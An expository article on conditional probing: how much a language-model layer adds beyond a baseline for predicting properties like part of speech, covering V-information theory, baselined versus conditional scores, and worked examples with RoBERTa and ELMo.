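# Conditional probing: measuring what a neural network layer adds beyond a baseline

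## Probes, baselines and usable information

Conditional probing measures how much a layer of a neural network helps to predict a property of a text, such as a word's part of speech, when the predictor already has a simpler source of information, called the baseline. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method in a study of two language models. The baseline in that study was the network's vector for a word before any other word in the sentence had influenced it. The method builds on an older practice, probing, and its theory is a variant of information theory that takes into account how much computation the reader of a signal can do.

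### Training a probe

A language model turns each word of a text into a vector, a list of numbers. The input embedding layer, or layer zero, gives each word a vector without using its context. Each later layer computes new vectors from those of the layer below, mixing in context from the other words. A word's vector at a given layer is that layer's representation of the word, written φ. In "they record the record", the word type "record" (a distinct word in the vocabulary) occurs as two tokens, first as a verb and then as a noun. The embedding layer gives both tokens the same vector, so their vectors can differ only in later layers.

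The two models in the 2021 study are small and old by current standards. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) presented one of them, ELMo. Its embedding layer builds a vector for each word from the word's characters, and two recurrent layers above it process the sentence word by word in both directions. ELMo was trained to predict each word from the words before it and, separately, from the words after it.

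Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) trained RoBERTa, a Transformer, to fill in masked words in over 160 gigabytes of English text. A Transformer is a network that can directly use the vectors of all the other words when it computes a new vector for each word. The base version of RoBERTa has an embedding layer and twelve Transformer layers, with 768 numbers in each vector.

To probe a layer, a researcher takes a text that people have labelled with the property of interest, runs it through the model and stores the vectors from that layer. The model's own weights stay frozen throughout. The researcher then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label Y from φ, and scores it on held-out text that played no part in the training. Hewitt and colleagues used about the simplest probe there is:

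f(φ) = softmax(Wφ + b)

Here W is a matrix with one row per label, b holds one number per label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. For RoBERTa-base and 17 part-of-speech tags, W and b together contain about 13,000 trainable numbers, a tiny fraction of the size of the frozen model.

### What the word alone gives away

This probe tagged 97.6% of words correctly on RoBERTa's fourth layer, the best layer for the task. The same kind of probe reached 90.8% on layer zero, which contains no information from context, so the fourth layer's score alone is weak evidence that the network encodes the sentence's grammar. Most English words nearly always take one part of speech, so a classifier that gives each word its usual tag will seldom be wrong. Context matters for the minority of words like "record", or "love", which is a noun in "love is blind" and can be a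 verb elsewhere.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) ran ELMo's character-based embeddings through recurrent layers with random weights. A linear probe on the output tagged 96.3% of words correctly, using a finer set of 45 tags, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's trained first layer and 96.6% on its second. Because the random layers have learned nothing about how context bears on grammar, the accuracy must come from the identities of the word and its neighbours, which survive the random mixing, and from what the probe itself learned in training. Hewitt and Liang argue that as long as a representation loses no information about its input, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task on top of it.

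This concern persists in work on newer models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, describes the risk that a probe exploits the link between a word's identity and its usual label. To prevent this, it keeps every word type in the training data out of the test data. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) instead compares the probe with a baseline. In one of its tests, on moral content, a probe on the model's internal vectors must score at least ten percentage points higher than a classifier that sees only the text's weighted word counts.

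Such a floor is called a baseline. A researcher can either subtract the baseline's score from the probe's score or give the probe the baseline's information. Either way, the result is a difference between two scores, so its meaning depends on what the score measures.

### Log loss, entropy and mutual information

Unlike accuracy, log loss depends on how sure the probe was. For each prediction, it is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the true label, in bits. The loss is 0 bits when that probability is 1, 1 bit when it is 1/2, and 2 bits when it is 1/4.

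Take a fair coin. With no clue, the best forecast is 50% heads, which costs 1 bit on every toss, and no other forecast does better on average. This lowest reachable average is the entropy of the coin, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). Now suppose that a witness reports the result and is right three times in four. The best forecast puts 75% on whatever the witness says, and it pays 0.415 bits when the witness is right and 2 bits when the witness is wrong, or 0.811 bits on average. That figure is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), where X is the report. The fall from 1 bit to 0.811, about 0.19 bits, is the mutual information between report and coin:

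I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

A forecaster who trusts the witness too much does worse. One who assigns 95% probability to every report being true has an average log loss of about 1.14 bits, which is higher than that of a forecaster with no witness. The expected log loss of any forecaster, including a probe, is at least the true conditional entropy, and the excess measures how far the forecasts are from the true probabilities.

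Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took this as the proper foundation for probing. They argued that if the aim is to estimate the mutual information between a representation and a label, the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest estimate, so there is no reason to prefer a simple probe to a complicated one. Using multi-layer probes and a set of 16 tags for English, they estimated the entropy of part of speech at 3.61 bits. Knowing only which word it was reduced this by about 82%, to 0.64 bits. The remaining entropy was 0.39 bits with fastText, a ready-made word embedding, and 0.23 bits with the contextual vectors of BERT (the Transformer whose design RoBERTa follows).

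### Why processing never raises mutual information

The trouble with this foundation is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. For any function t,

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Applying a function to X cannot add information about Y. A network layer is a function of the sentence, so its mutual information with any label is at most that of the raw sentence, whatever the network learned in training.

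Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would reveal facts about English but nothing about BERT, because BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. They assumed that no two words in context ever receive exactly the same vector, which is a mild assumption because vectors of real numbers so rarely coincide. The sentence can then, in principle, be recovered from its vectors. Neither computing the vectors from the sentence nor recovering the sentence from the vectors can increase the mutual information with syntax, so the two quantities must be equal.

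Hewitt's blog post on the 2021 paper, titled *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, illustrates what mutual information misses. Two boxes each take in a hard logic puzzle, in which a set of true-or-false variables has to satisfy a long list of conditions. The first box solves the puzzle and prints the solution in a private code, with one nonsense word for "true" and another for "false". The second, the id box, prints a serial number that is different for every puzzle. Both outputs determine the solution in principle, so both have the same mutual information with it. But a few worked examples are enough to decode the first box's output, while someone given the serial number would still have to solve the puzzle. Hewitt claims that the layers of a neural network are often like the first box, in that they hold the result of useful work in an unfamiliar format, which the probe decodes.

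The measurements in the 2020 paper also fit poorly with the theory behind them. The inequality implies that contextual vectors contain at least as much information about part of speech as a fixed embedding of the word. Yet in six of the eleven languages that Pimentel and colleagues tested, the estimated gain from BERT over fastText was zero or negative. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set, and called for a formal account of "ease of extraction". That explanation seems right, but it implies that a trained probe measures what one kind of classifier managed to extract, rather than mutual information.

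### V-entropy and V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limit into the definition. They first fix a predictive family V, the set of functions that the predictor may use. For a probe this could be all functions of the form softmax(Wφ + b). The V-entropy of Y given X is then the lowest expected log loss that any member of the family can reach:

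H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[x](y) ]

The symbol f[x](y) stands for the probability that f gives to the label y on seeing x. "Inf" (infimum) means the minimum, or the value that the losses approach if no single function attains it. Without any input, H_V(Y) is the lowest expected loss that the family can reach by giving the same forecast every time. V-information is the fall from one to the other:

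I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

A coin toss shows how V-information differs from mutual information. Suppose someone tosses a coin out of sight and then holds up a card. After heads the card reads 2, and after tails it reads 1 or 3 with equal chance. The card reveals the result, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Let V contain only the functions softmax(Wx + b) of the number on the card. Such a function can make heads steadily more likely or steadily less likely as the number rises, but neither helps because the number for heads lies between the two numbers for tails. The best forecast in V is 50% whatever the card reads, so the V-information is zero. If the number is replaced by its distance from 2, which is 0 for heads and 1 for tails, the same family can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The V-information is then 1 bit, although the mutual information is still 1 bit, as before.

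Xu and colleagues make the same point with an encrypted message. The encrypted text and the plain text are equally informative about any label to a reader with unlimited computing power, but an ordinary language-processing program can extract almost nothing from the encrypted text. For such a program, decryption raises the V-information from about zero to a substantial amount. They describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because a computed feature creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording, since nobody disputes the inequality as a theorem about mutual information.

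V must meet one technical condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance, meaning that for every forecast a member of the family can make, some member makes that forecast regardless of the input. The affine probe satisfies this, since setting W to zero leaves a constant forecast determined by b. Under this condition, V-information is never negative, and it is zero when X and Y are independent. Enlarging the family never raises the V-entropies, and if V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. For numerical labels and a family of linear predictors with fixed Gaussian noise, it becomes the variance that a linear regression explains. The notation includes an arrow because V-information depends on direction. Some functions are easy to compute but very hard to invert, so X may be highly informative about Y for a given family while Y is nearly useless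 for predicting X. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the whole notion "observer-relative".

An ordinary probing experiment comes close to estimating these quantities. Training a probe to minimise log loss approximates the search for the best f in V, and the probe's average loss on held-out text estimates the expectation. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) points out that estimating one V-information value takes only two trained models, one with the input and one without. Xu and colleagues also proved a bound on the error of an estimate from a finite sample. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and is looser for richer families, which is a practical reason to keep V small.

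The probe on RoBERTa's layer zero had a V-entropy of 0.336 bits for part of speech, and the probe on layer four had 0.117. A probe would have these losses if it gave the correct tag a probability of 79% every time in the first case and 92% in the second. The difference of 0.219 bits measures how much easier the tags are to read from layer four than from layer zero, but not how much layer four would add for a predictor that also keeps layer zero. Measuring that requires extending the definition of Xu and colleagues, which allows only a single input X, to several inputs.

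## Subtracting a baseline and conditioning on it

The natural way to test what a layer adds to a baseline is to train a probe that reads both. Hewitt and colleagues built conditional probing on this idea. Before that, the usual practice, which they call baselined probing, was to probe the layer and the baseline separately and compare the scores. The two methods need almost the same experiments, but they can disagree about whether the layer adds anything.

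### The two procedures

Let Perf(R) be the held-out score of a probe trained on the input R, in any measure where higher is better, such as accuracy or log loss with its sign reversed. Baselined probing scores a layer as

Perf(φ) − Perf(B)

Zhang and Bowman (2018) reported results this way in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They trained recurrent networks on several tasks, including translation, predicting the next word and reproducing the input sentence, to find out which task taught a network the most about grammar. Their baseline gave each word its most common tag in the training data, from a set of 45, and tagged 89.9% of words correctly. The best layer of a bidirectional language model reached 97.0%, a baselined score of about +7 points. The second layer of one network trained to reproduce its input reached only 70.2%, or about −20 points.

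A score of −20 points means that a probe does much worse with this layer than a table of words and their usual tags. It leaves open whether the layer contains something about context that the table lacks. Conditional probing addresses that by giving the baseline to both probes:

Perf([B;φ]) − Perf([B;0])

The brackets stand for two vectors joined end to end, and 0 is a vector of zeros the same length as φ. For RoBERTa-base, with layer zero as the baseline, this doubles each probe's input to 1,536 numbers. The layer isn't penalized for lacking information that B supplies, because the first probe can get it from B, and it gets no credit for repeating that information, because the second probe also has B.

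The zeros only hold the place of the missing layer. An affine probe multiplies each half of its input by its own block of weights and adds the results:

W_B B + W_φ φ + b

Replacing φ with zeros removes the middle term and leaves an ordinary probe on B. Any other constant vector would add the same amount to the scores on every token, which the probe can offset by changing b. Hewitt and colleagues therefore allow any constant, or a probe trained on B alone. The choice made almost no difference for part of speech on RoBERTa, where the double-width baseline probe had a loss of 0.335 bits and the probe on layer zero alone had 0.336.

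### A layer that encodes only the ambiguous words

Suppose a language has two tags, noun and verb. Three quarters of all tokens are words that always take the same tag, half of them nouns and half verbs. The remaining quarter are ambiguous words like "record", each of which is a noun half the time and a verb half the time. The baseline B is the word itself. The layer φ encodes the correct tag for the ambiguous tokens and has the same value for all the others.

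With no input, the uncertainty about the tag is 1 bit. Three probes then give the following losses:

- With the word alone, the tag is certain for 75% of tokens and a coin toss for 25%, so H(Y|B) = 0.25 bits.
- With the layer alone, the tag is certain for the 25% that are ambiguous words. For the other 75% the layer's value is constant and the tag could be either, so H(Y|φ) = 0.75 bits.
- With both, the word settles the unambiguous cases and the layer settles the rest, so H(Y|B,φ) = 0.

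Baselined probing gives 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50 bits. Conditional probing gives 0.25 − 0 = +0.25 bits, which is all the uncertainty that remained after knowing the word.

An affine probe can get arbitrarily close to these losses. Let φ be 1 for an ambiguous noun, −1 for an ambiguous verb and 0 for everything else, and let B have one coordinate for each word type. The probe then adds a number learned for the word to a multiple of φ. The learned number determines the tag for unambiguous words. With that number set to zero for ambiguous words, φ determines their tags. As the weights grow, the loss approaches zero, so the V-entropies for this family equal the ordinary entropies above.

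Hewitt's blog post makes the same point with accuracy, using one sentence that contains "record" as both a noun and a verb. A probe on the word gets 75% of the tags right, because it has to give both occurrences the same tag. A layer that encodes a word's tag only when it is not the word's most common one gets 25%, and the word and layer together get 100%. The baselined score is therefore −50 points and the conditional score is +25 points. These scores resemble the figures in bits only by coincidence. Measured by accuracy, the two-tag language above would give 87.5% for the word, 62.5% for the layer and 100% for both, so the baselined score would be −25 points and the conditional score +12.5 points.

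Other layers in the same language show how far the two scores can separate. All figures are in bits, and H(Y|B) is 0.25 throughout.

| What the layer encodes | H(Y\|φ) | H(Y\|B,φ) | Baselined score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct tag of every token | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| The correct tag of ambiguous words only | 0.75 | 0 | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| The correct tag of unambiguous words only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
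| Nothing | 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |

Baselined probing gives a higher score to a layer that only repeats information available from the word alone than to a layer that resolves every ambiguous case. Conditional probing scores the second layer higher.

The difference matters most when a researcher compares layers of the same network. Suppose a lower layer encodes the tag of every token and a higher layer encodes it only for ambiguous words. The baselined score falls from +0.25 to −0.50 bits, which looks as though the network discards part of speech in the higher layer. The conditional score stays at +0.25 because the higher layer has lost only information that the word alone supplies. Hewitt and Liang suspected a similar effect in ELMo, where probes predict part of speech better from the first layer than from the second, but the first layer may also make the word easier to identify.

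### The gap between the scores

With log loss as the measure, baselined probing estimates H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|φ), and conditional probing estimates H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,φ). Here H_V(Y|B,φ) is the V-entropy when the probe reads both vectors. Subtracting the baselined score from the conditional score cancels H_V(Y|B):

conditional − baselined = H_V(Y|φ) − H_V(Y|B,φ) = I_V(B→Y|φ)

This follows algebraically from the two definitions, so it holds for any network and any property. The right-hand side is a conditional V-information with the usual roles exchanged. It measures how much the baseline would still add for a predictor that already has the layer, which is the baseline's help with the property that the layer no longer makes readable. In the "record" example, the gap is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75 bits, the distance from −0.50 to +0.25. For the layer that encodes every tag, the gap is zero and the two methods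 agree.

The same cancellation works for measured scores in any unit. If both methods subtract the same baseline score, the gap between their results is Perf([B;φ]) − Perf(φ).

The identity also makes negative baselined scores interpretable. By its formal definition, conditional V-information is never negative, so when the baselined score is negative, the gap must be at least as large as the score's absolute value. In the Turkish result of Pimentel and colleagues, for example, the loss was 0.13 bits higher with BERT than with fastText. If those losses were the V-entropies of a single family, adding the fastText vector to BERT's would reduce the loss by at least 0.13 bits. The two losses don't show whether BERT's vector would add anything to fastText's, so testing that requires a probe on both vectors.

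In practice, probes may not reach their V-entropy, especially with little training data. Zhang and Bowman tested the second layer of a network with random weights. It scored 0.6 points above their baseline when the probe was trained on all the labelled sentences, but 13 points below when it was trained on 1% of them. The layer was untrained in both cases, so the change came from how much the probe and the baseline could learn from the labels. A negative score from a small data set is therefore weak evidence that a layer has lost information.

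### When subtraction is enough

Pimentel and colleagues had proved a result under which the gap disappears. They compare a representation with what they call a control function of it, such as the identity of the word, and define the gain as the difference between the two amounts of mutual information. If B is a function of φ, then

I(φ;Y) − I(B;Y) = I(φ;Y|B)

The left side is what baselined probing would estimate with perfect probes, and the right side is the information that φ adds once B is known. They are equal because B can be computed from φ and so adds nothing to it. Under their assumption that no two words in context share a vector, a word's contextual vector always determines the word. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the 2020 experiments therefore target a conditional quantity but use the baselined procedure, with one probe on φ and another on B.

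The proof fails for V-information because the probe family may be unable to compute B from φ. Suppose that the layer in the "record" example also contained each word's identity, but in a code that no affine probe could use. The layer's mutual information with the tag would rise to the full 1 bit, and both methods would give +0.25 with perfect probes. With affine probes, the scores would still be −0.50 and +0.25. A positive gap therefore shows that the chosen family can no longer extract some of the baseline's information from the layer. The network may have erased that information or stored it in a form the family cannot use.

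Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, derives the same gap for numerical properties, measured by R², the share of the property's variance that a probe explains. Both scores there are divided by the headroom, the distance between what the baseline predicts and what the full input allows, so the gap becomes

(R² from B and φ − R² from φ) / headroom

Garg describes it as information that the baseline carries and the representation has discarded. That wording suits Garg's case, where every predictor is the best possible one, but "discarded" is too strong for a linear probe, for the reason just given. Garg also concludes that the subtracted score can understate what a layer adds to the baseline but cannot overstate it. The same holds for V-information, because I_V(B→Y|φ) is never negative either.

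Estimates can break the rule slightly. In one test, Garg used linear probes on a Transformer that had learned to pool the results of simulated studies. The mean R² was 0.60 from the layer alone and 0.59 with the baseline added, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The layer had kept nearly all the useful information in the baseline, so subtraction and conditioning gave almost the same answer.

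Conditioning on the baseline does not always turn a layer's negative score positive. Garg also probed Othello-GPT, a Transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello, for the state of each square. The baseline recorded which player had last placed a disc on the square and ignored flips, which change a disc's colour. When the labels were black, white and empty, linear probes were right 76.8% of the time with the baseline, 74.5% with the layer and 76.7% with both. The baselined score was −2.3 points and the conditional score was −0.1, so for a linear probe this layer added nothing to the record of placements. When the labels instead gave the owner relative to the player about to move, the figures were 80.8%, 98.6% and 98.9%, and the layer scored about 18 points by both methods. Adding the baseline to the layer raised accuracy by at most about 2 points in either case.

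### What each score answers

In *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) describe baselined probing as measuring how much more information a probe can extract from the representation than from the baseline. They describe conditional probing as measuring how much of the information extractable from the representation does not overlap with the baseline.

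The baselined score is the right one for choosing a single input. An engineer who wants to train a tagger on one vector per word, either the embedding or a higher layer, needs to know which gives the better tagger. The layer in the "record" example would be a bad choice, and its score of −0.50 bits fairly reflects that. Zhang and Bowman had a similar purpose, since they wanted to know which training task produced the most useful representations for other systems.

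The conditional score is the right measure of what a network has computed from context. The word's identity is already available at the input, so a later layer's score should not depend on whether the layer retains it. An engineer who can feed both vectors to the tagger also needs this score, because it shows how much improvement to expect from adding the layer.

Conditional probing cannot distinguish the layer that encodes every tag from the layer that encodes only the ambiguous ones. Both score +0.25 bits, although the second is nearly useless by itself, and only the gap distinguishes them. Conditional probing already requires a probe on the baseline and a probe on both inputs, so one more probe, on the layer alone, is enough to compute the baselined score and the gap.

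## The formal definition of conditional V-information

Xu and colleagues defined V-information for a single input, so their theory has no term for what a layer adds to a baseline. Hewitt and colleagues added one by changing how the theory represents an input the predictor doesn't receive.

### Replacing the null input

In the 2020 theory, a predictor without access to X receives the symbol ∅ instead. Every function in V must therefore accept ∅ as well as every possible value of X. Optional ignorance requires that, for any forecast a function in V can make, V also contains a function that makes that forecast for ∅ and for every value of X.

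With two inputs, each needs its own null symbol, and a function must handle four cases: both values present, only the first missing, only the second missing, or both missing. The theory then needs a separate ignorance condition for each subset of inputs that the predictor might lack, and each added input doubles the number of subsets. Treating the thirteen layers of RoBERTa-base (the embedding layer and twelve Transformer layers) as separate inputs would give 8,192 subsets. The null symbol also fits poorly with a probe, which multiplies vectors by a matrix, because ∅ is not a vector.

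Hewitt and colleagues remove ∅ and split the n inputs, X₁ to Xₙ, into a known set C and an unknown set C̄. The predictor receives the true values of the known inputs and a fixed value, ā, in place of the unknown ones. Since ā is the same for every example, it contains no information about the label. One choice of ā is the vector of zeros that replaces the missing layer in conditional probing.

### The option to ignore an input

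Optional ignorance now takes a different form. Take any function in V and fix its unknown inputs at any values. What remains is a rule for making forecasts from the known inputs alone. V must contain a function that follows the same rule whatever values the unknown inputs take. In symbols, for every split of the inputs, every f in V and every value c̄ of the unknown inputs:

there is an f′ in V such that f′[c, c̄′] = f[c, c̄] for all c and all c̄′

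The same f′ must work for every value c of the known inputs. The formula printed in the 2021 paper is too weak because it lets f′ change with c, and a softmax probe that ignores all its inputs can match f at any single value of c. The paper's verbal explanation and proofs rely on the stronger version. This condition still covers every split of the inputs, with one rule and no extra symbols.

An affine probe on a baseline and a layer satisfies it. The probe is

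f[B, φ] = softmax(W_B B + W_φ φ + b)

If φ is fixed at some vector a, the term W_φ a is a constant. Replacing W_φ with zeros and b with b + W_φ a gives a probe f′ whose forecast is f[B, a] for every B, whatever φ is. The same substitution works for ignoring B, or both inputs. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a network with one hidden layer, which can ignore an input if training can set that input's first-layer weights to zero.

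A network whose first layer has frozen random weights may be unable to ignore an input, because the frozen layer mixes the inputs before they reach any trainable weights. Suppose the frozen layer passes on only the sum X₁ + X₂, and the trainable part is an affine map of this sum followed by softmax. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coin tosses, each scored +1 or −1, and let the label be X₁. With X₂ held at zero, the sum equals X₁, and the loss can approach zero. With the real X₂, the sum is zero half the time, and both labels are then equally likely, so the loss cannot fall below 0.5 bits. Adding X₂ therefore makes the predictions worse, and its conditional V-information given X₁ is −0.5 bits. A frozen layer avoids this problem only if the layers after it can undo the mixing.

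### V-entropy with several inputs

For a family that meets the condition, the V-entropy of Y given the known set C is

H_V(Y|C) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[c, ā](y) ]

The value of ā doesn't affect the lowest reachable loss, because for any f used with one constant, some f′ makes the same forecasts with any other constant.

Conditional V-information is the fall in V-entropy when an input X moves from the unknown set to the known set:

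I_V(X→Y|C) = H_V(Y|C) − H_V(Y|C, X)

If C is empty, this is ordinary V-information. If C contains only the baseline and X is the layer, it is I_V(φ→Y|B), the quantity that conditional probing estimates. Hewitt and colleagues prove that for a single input their definition gives the same values as the 2020 one. The proof translates each kind of family into the other. For example, it replaces each function that accepts ∅ with two ordinary functions, one that makes the same forecasts on real values and one that always gives the original function's forecast for ∅.

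The inputs in the definition do not have to be layers of a network. *RORA* (2024) uses the definition to evaluate free-text rationales, which are written explanations that accompany an answer. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, to estimate how much a text adds to a time series for forecasting that series.

### Why the value is never negative

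Non-negativity follows from optional ignorance in four steps:

1. Take any f in V and its expected loss when the predictor knows the baseline and a constant a replaces the layer.
2. By optional ignorance, V contains an f′ that makes the same forecasts from the baseline whatever the layer's value is. When f′ receives the real layer, it has the same expected loss as f had with the constant.
3. H_V(Y|B,φ) is the lowest loss that any member of V can reach with both inputs. Since f′ is one of those members, H_V(Y|B,φ) is no higher than the loss of f.
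4. This holds for every f, including those whose loss comes arbitrarily close to H_V(Y|B). Therefore H_V(Y|B,φ) ≤ H_V(Y|B), and the difference between them is at least zero.

For an affine probe, this means setting W_φ to zero always makes the larger probe do as well as the baseline probe. The proof applies only to the best member of V, so a trained probe can still produce a negative score.

Hewitt and colleagues also prove that enlarging a family never raises its V-entropy, whatever set C is known. This property, called monotonicity, does not extend to conditional V-information, which is the difference between two V-entropies. A larger family can reduce both, so what a layer adds to a baseline may rise or fall.

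Under the third property they prove, independence, an input adds nothing if it is independent of the label and the known inputs taken together. If a predictor in V is given a fixed value of the layer, some member of V makes the same forecasts while ignoring the layer. Independence means that fixing this value leaves the distribution of B and Y unchanged, so the predictor's expected loss at that value is at least H_V(Y|B). The same bound holds for the average over all the layer's values, so the layer cannot reduce the V-entropy, and by non-negativity it cannot raise it.

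Conditional V-information can be positive even when φ is independent of the label. Suppose B and φ are independent fair coin tosses, and Y indicates whether they match. Neither toss helps to predict Y by itself, but together they determine it. φ adds 1 bit to B if the family can compare the tosses, as networks with a hidden layer can, but adds nothing if the family contains only affine probes. Enlarging the family can therefore raise conditional V-information.

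### How it differs from Shannon information

Contributions from successive inputs add up as they do for mutual information. For a baseline and a layer,

I_V(B→Y) + I_V(φ→Y|B) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|B,φ)

The intermediate term H_V(Y|B) cancels. With more inputs, every intermediate entropy cancels in the same way, so the sum equals the total fall in V-entropy. The total is the same whatever order the inputs are added in, but the individual contributions generally depend on the order. In the earlier example of a language with two tags, a layer that encodes every tag contributes 0.25 bits if it is added after the word and 1 bit if it is added before. Contributions measured with mutual information also depend on order, so under either theory a conditional score does not measure the layer's intrinsic share of the information.

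Unlike mutual information, V-information is not symmetric. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) derives the symmetry of mutual information from the chain rule, H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X). The rule can split the uncertainty about a pair of variables in either order, and rearranging the terms gives I(X;Y) = I(Y;X). Xu and colleagues note that the chain rule fails for V-entropy in general. The telescoping sum above does not depend on this rule, because the label stays the same throughout and only the set of known inputs grows. Reversing the direction, however, changes what the functions must predict. A part-of-speech probe turns 768 numbers into probabilities for 17 tags, while a probe in the other direction would have to turn a tag into a distribution over vectors, which requires a different family of functions.

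The data-processing inequality also fails, so conditional V-information can be positive even when φ is a function of B. The conditional mutual information I(φ;Y|B) is zero in that case, because anyone with unlimited computing power can work out φ from B. In the earlier card example, let B be the number on the card and φ its distance from 2. An affine probe on B alone has a loss of 1 bit, and adding φ brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the conditional V-information is 1 bit. It would be zero if V contained every function, so enlarging the family lowers conditional V-information in this example.

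"Beyond the baseline" thus means beyond what the chosen family can extract from the baseline. If the baseline were the embeddings of all the words in a sentence, every later layer would be a function of those embeddings, so its conditional mutual information would be zero. Its conditional V-information would still be positive if the layer made the property easier for the family to extract. When the baseline is only one word's embedding, a positive score can reflect information from context, a more convenient encoding of the word itself, or both, and the definition does not distinguish between these cases.

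For the same reason, conditional V-information can exceed conditional mutual information. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022), which proposes restricting V to the functions that a component of the model could compute, relies on mutual information being an upper limit for a single input. It divides V-information by mutual information to find what percentage of the information the family can extract. The limit holds for an affine softmax probe because, without any input, the probe can match the overall frequencies of the labels, so H_V(Y) = H(Y). With a baseline, H_V(Y|B) may be well above H(Y|B), and any part of that gap the layer closes counts toward its conditional V-information. In the card example, the corresponding percentage would require dividing 1 bit by zero. The limit holds again if the family can make the best possible forecast from the baseline alone.

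*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) lists the data-processing inequality among three apparent paradoxes that arise partly because Shannon's theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. It proposes another remedy, epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

### The gain and its shortcut

Pimentel and colleagues could estimate a conditional quantity by plain subtraction because their baseline B is a function of the representation φ. Two equalities show that their gain, I(φ;Y) − I(B;Y), is I(φ;Y|B):

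I(B;Y) + I(φ;Y|B) = I(B,φ;Y) = I(φ;Y)

The sum on the left telescopes, and adding B back to φ changes nothing.

For V-information the left-hand equality still holds, but the right-hand one needs V to be able to compute B from φ. Affine probes can do it if the baseline is itself an affine function of the layer, say B = Aφ + d. The probe's scores are then

W_B(Aφ + d) + W_φ φ + b = (W_B A + W_φ)φ + (W_B d + b)

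The right-hand side is an affine probe on φ alone, so subtraction and conditioning have the same target. But Pimentel and colleagues prove only that some function recovers the word from its contextual vector, and that function may not be affine. They acknowledge it may be arbitrarily hard to approximate in practice.

Their own error analysis shows what happens when probes fall short. Call the amount by which a probe's loss exceeds the true conditional entropy its excess loss. Then

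estimated gain = true gain + excess loss on B − excess loss on φ

An estimate can therefore be too high or too low, and it is negative when the excess loss on φ is large enough. Pimentel and colleagues tried to keep both excess losses small by training 50 multi-layer probes for each estimate and choosing the best on validation data. If V is a restricted family, more searching and more data may not eliminate the excess loss, because even the best function in V may have some.

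### Should probing estimate mutual information?

The choice of procedure reflects a disagreement about what probing is for. Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy because they think probing should estimate mutual information, which does not distinguish between the two.

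With perfect probes, the gain over a word-identity baseline is the amount that the rest of the sentence reveals about the label once the word is known. This gain would be the same for every layer and every model that gives each word in context a unique vector, so it could not be used to compare layers.

Hewitt and colleagues accept the theorem but take it as evidence that mutual information is the wrong quantity to measure, because it does not increase when a network makes a property easier to use. They treat V as a hypothesis about the form in which a network stores a property. They cite Hewitt and Manning's 2019 proposal that distances in a sentence's syntax tree appear as squared distances between word vectors after a linear transformation. Testing that proposal requires a probe restricted to that form, because a more powerful probe would test a different hypothesis.

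The reply is convincing for comparisons between layers because it provides something to measure. It also makes every result depend on the choice of the family V. The theory doesn't specify which family to use, and Hewitt and colleagues deliberately decline to name a correct one. Pimentel and colleagues' argument still counts against the stronger claim that a simple probe's failure shows the information is absent, since the information may be present in a form the probe cannot extract.

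The disagreement later narrowed. A footnote in the 2020 paper had already named Xu and colleagues' theory as a possible attempt to formalize ease of extraction. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) then wrote that the earlier analysis had covered only the limiting case of unlimited data and computation, where there is no reason to use a pretrained model. They treat a probe as a Bayesian agent that starts with prior beliefs about the right parameters and updates them on N labelled examples. Their Bayesian mutual information is how much the agent's expected log loss on new examples falls when it is given the representation.

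This quantity can be negative, because an agent with little data may draw wrong conclusions from a long vector. In their experiments with very few labels, predictions that used BERT's vectors were worse than predictions that ignored them. As N grows, the value approaches ordinary mutual information if the true distribution is among those the agent considers possible. Otherwise, under some technical assumptions, it approaches V-information as Xu and colleagues defined it.

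The remaining disagreement is whether the measure should depend on the number of labelled examples. Pimentel and Cotterell criticize V-information because its value does not depend on how much data is available. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately leave out the speed of learning and ask only how well the best function in V can predict the property. For researchers who want to include how hard the property is to learn, they point to minimum description length probing, which Voita and Titov proposed in 2020. It measures how many bits it takes to transmit both the probe and the labels, and they note that a researcher could condition on a baseline there too.

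## What counts as information beyond the baseline

The same layer can have a conditional score of zero with one family of probes and one bit with another. Three cases built from fair bits, which are 0 or 1 with equal probability, show how this happens. They are small enough that we can calculate both Shannon information and V-information exactly.

### A layer that repeats the baseline

Suppose the baseline B and the layer φ are both copies of the property Y. B alone determines Y, so H(Y|B) is zero and the conditional mutual information is 0 bits. An affine probe with a large enough weight on B can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero with or without φ, so the conditional V-information is also 0 bits.

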